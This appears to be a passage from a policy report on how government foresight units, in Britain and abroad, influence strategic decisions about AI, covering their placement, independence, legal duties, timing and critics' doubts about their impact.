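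The Liaison Committee's *Urgent reform of Whitehall culture required to improve strategic decision making* (2024) came out on 29 May, after the prime minister had called an election. It called for five or six national priorities at the start of each parliament, a smaller Cabinet Office and foresight "clearly connected to decision-making". The MPs also wanted a Committee for the Future, modelled on Finland's, to question ministers about long-term plans. According to Markson's *Senior MPs urge civil service to 'break cycle of siloed, short-term thinking'* (2024), they thought that the Treasury's culture and processes often stopped it from helping with strategy, but that breaking it up would be too disruptive.

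In April 2025 the new government replied that strategic thinking was already at the heart of its work. The Liaison Committee (2025) reports that the government adopted a working definition of strategy but refused to support a Committee for the Future. A definition requires nothing of ministers, whereas the committee would have given MPs a regular occasion to ask them which futures they had considered. The School of International Futures' *Why long-term national strategy is critical for British democracy* reports that the idea was gaining support again by 2026.

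Better structures may achieve little if ministers don't want the advice. Bernard Jenkin, who led the inquiry, had been pressing governments on strategy since 2010. He recalled David Cameron, then prime minister, telling him, "I prefer to remain flexible" (Brecknell, 2024, *Can government change its culture of short-termism?*).

### Closeness to the head of government

All but one of the eight countries in the School of International Futures' study had a central foresight unit, and the school concluded that closeness to power affected influence. Britain's history offers some support for this. The Science and Technology Committee's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014) blamed the modest impact of GO-Science's foresight team largely on its location in the business department. The MPs wanted all of GO-Science moved to the Cabinet Office.

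But the same inquiry also found a counterexample in a new horizon-scanning programme, meant to spot early signs of change, which the government had already placed in the Cabinet Office. The MPs found that the programme's governing bodies consisted entirely of civil servants and excluded outside expertise. Later that year, the Cabinet Office (2014) announced that its team would merge with GO-Science's to combine their skills and contacts. Singapore's centre, inside the Prime Minister's Office, is closer to power than almost any other unit, yet there is no public evidence that it has changed an AI decision.

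One disadvantage of being close to the prime minister is that central units can seem remote from the daily work of making policy, as departments told the School of International Futures. A central unit may know what the cabinet will discuss next week but not how a hospital buys software. The best-documented use of Britain's AI scenarios was in the health department, not the prime minister's office.

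### Protection from political control

America's Strategic Futures Group is the clearest case for protecting foresight units, because an internal reorganisation was enough to abolish it. Finland's Sitra is a safer model because it is a public fund with its own money and reports to parliament instead of to ministers.

A foresight unit that is protected from closure may still not influence decisions. No single government can close the OECD's foresight unit, but it is unclear whether any government has used its AI scenarios in a decision. Units can also survive without this protection. Singapore's foresight office has had no comparable independence, but it has continued under various names since 1995, in a country where the same party has governed throughout.

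Access to decision-makers and independence from them conflict. A unit in the prime minister's office can warn that AI may soon make a flagship training scheme pointless, and the prime minister may listen. But the prime minister can also stop the unit from publishing the warning, or abolish the unit. An independent institute can publish the same warning safely, but the government may ignore it. Relying on one powerful supporter makes the problem worse, because the unit may not survive that person's departure.

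Flinders told the Liaison Committee that the Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy is independent by law, and that both parliament and the government must formally respond to its advice. The council therefore doesn't need a minister's support to get a response, though parliament and the government can still reject its advice.

A government could have an independent body publish AI capability trajectories and a small team close to the prime minister apply them to decisions. Ministers could then reject a trajectory but not delete it, and the team would not have to defend unwelcome technical judgements alone.

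### A formal point of use

A formal requirement may help foresight work influence decisions. Nobody has to use the EU's joint trends reports, and its AI laws show no clear sign of their influence. By contrast, Britain's Climate Change Act set a long-term target in law. Jill Rutter, a former Treasury official, told MPs that this had shaped later thinking and made climate policy less vulnerable to passing pressures.

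A legal duty to do foresight can also have very little effect. In 1974 the US House of Representatives told nearly all its standing committees to do forecasting in their fields. Some interviewees told the School of International Futures that very few do it, because nobody holds them to account. Wales requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, but Sophie Howe, its former commissioner for future generations, told the Liaison Committee that an organisation can still "pay lip service" to such a law. Britain's health department, by contrast, used the AI scenarios although it apparently had no legal duty to.

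New Zealand requires the head of each government department to publish a briefing on long-term risks and opportunities every three years, but this doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. A stronger rule would apply to the decision itself. For example, the UK Treasury could ask any department that wants more than £500 million over ten years to show how its plan would perform if AI progress slowed and if it accelerated.

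The school found no finance ministry that used its power over budgets in this way, although the same study describes a unit in Singapore's finance ministry with a mandate to build futures work into budgeting. It is unclear whether that unit has changed any budget.

### Timing

Foresight reports can arrive too late to influence decisions, as the EU's 2024 trends report did with the AI Act. According to the School of International Futures' *Politicians, Future Generations and protecting Democracy*, MPs on the Liaison Committee suggested avoiding this problem in Britain by publishing an annual trends report alongside the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws.

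Timing each edition of *Global Trends* for the start of a presidential term was not enough for it to influence decisions. GO-Science's outline was ready for the 2023 summit, but there is no sign that it changed any delegation's position.

The experiments suggest that foresight work is more likely to influence decisions if it reaches people before they have made up their minds, which usually happens long before a strategy appears. The spending review may therefore be a better time than the King's Speech, and the months when departments write their bids would be better still.

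Units can also gather evidence before policymakers ask for it. Canada's foresight unit, Policy Horizons, studied social trends while policymakers cared mainly about the economy and national security. When their interest changed, the unit had the evidence ready.

Short papers help a unit use such an opening. Jon Day, an official, told the Science and Technology Committee that the horizon-scanning papers for the group chaired by Jeremy Heywood, then cabinet secretary, ran to five or six pages, although the work behind them was much longer.

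### What is different about AI

Most of this research covers foresight in general, with little about AI specifically. The main difficulty with AI is how quickly it changes. At their recent pace, AI time horizons would grow about 1,000-fold in the three years between New Zealand's briefings. A fixed schedule therefore works badly for AI, although it works well for slower changes such as population ageing. Requiring departments to use the latest capability estimates whenever they make a large decision would avoid this problem.

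Another difficulty is that companies hold much of the information foresight units need. Even METR had to redact part of its evidence on Anthropic's progress. A demographer can forecast pupil numbers from public records, but a foresight unit has to ask AI developers how fast their research is going, and those developers may profit if governments expect rapid progress. A unit protected from ministers would still be exposed to this influence.

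There are also few specialists to ask, and some of them worked on more than one of the official documents. A minister who sees the same point in several of those documents may therefore overestimate how many people have checked it.

### Whether foresight mostly justifies decisions already made

Sceptics suspect that governments use foresight mainly to make settled policies look well considered. MPs raised a similar worry in 2014 when they called the Cabinet Office programme an "echo chamber". The European Commission's 2025 foresight report praised AI policies that the Commission had already adopted. Oliver (2023), who has spent years helping practitioners use scenarios, writes that evidence of organisations successfully turning scenario work into strategy "remains tenuous".

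Practitioners reply that critics look for influence in the wrong place. One told the School of International Futures that reports are "a very limited part of what we are doing", because the aim is to change how officials think. This is the second contribution Habegger describes. A workshop participant added that recommendations survive but the scenarios behind them disappear, which would explain why so few policy papers cite the scenarios.

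The transport experiments give this reply some support. At the state department, the share of judgements in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73% over the day, which would be strange if scenarios only confirmed what people already wanted. The support is limited, though, because those experts had no policy of their own to defend.

Practitioners' usual measures of success are less convincing. Many treat continuing demand as a sign of impact, but a minister who wants political cover for a decision will also order more scenarios. Policy Horizons counts its own continued existence as a sign of influence, but the Strategic Futures Group would also have met that test until the month it closed.

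A more informative measure would be how often an exercise leads officials to drop an option they had favoured. Foresight staff are badly placed to assess this themselves. A witness told the Science and Technology Committee that the people who do horizon scanning are the least able to judge whether it is going in the right direction.
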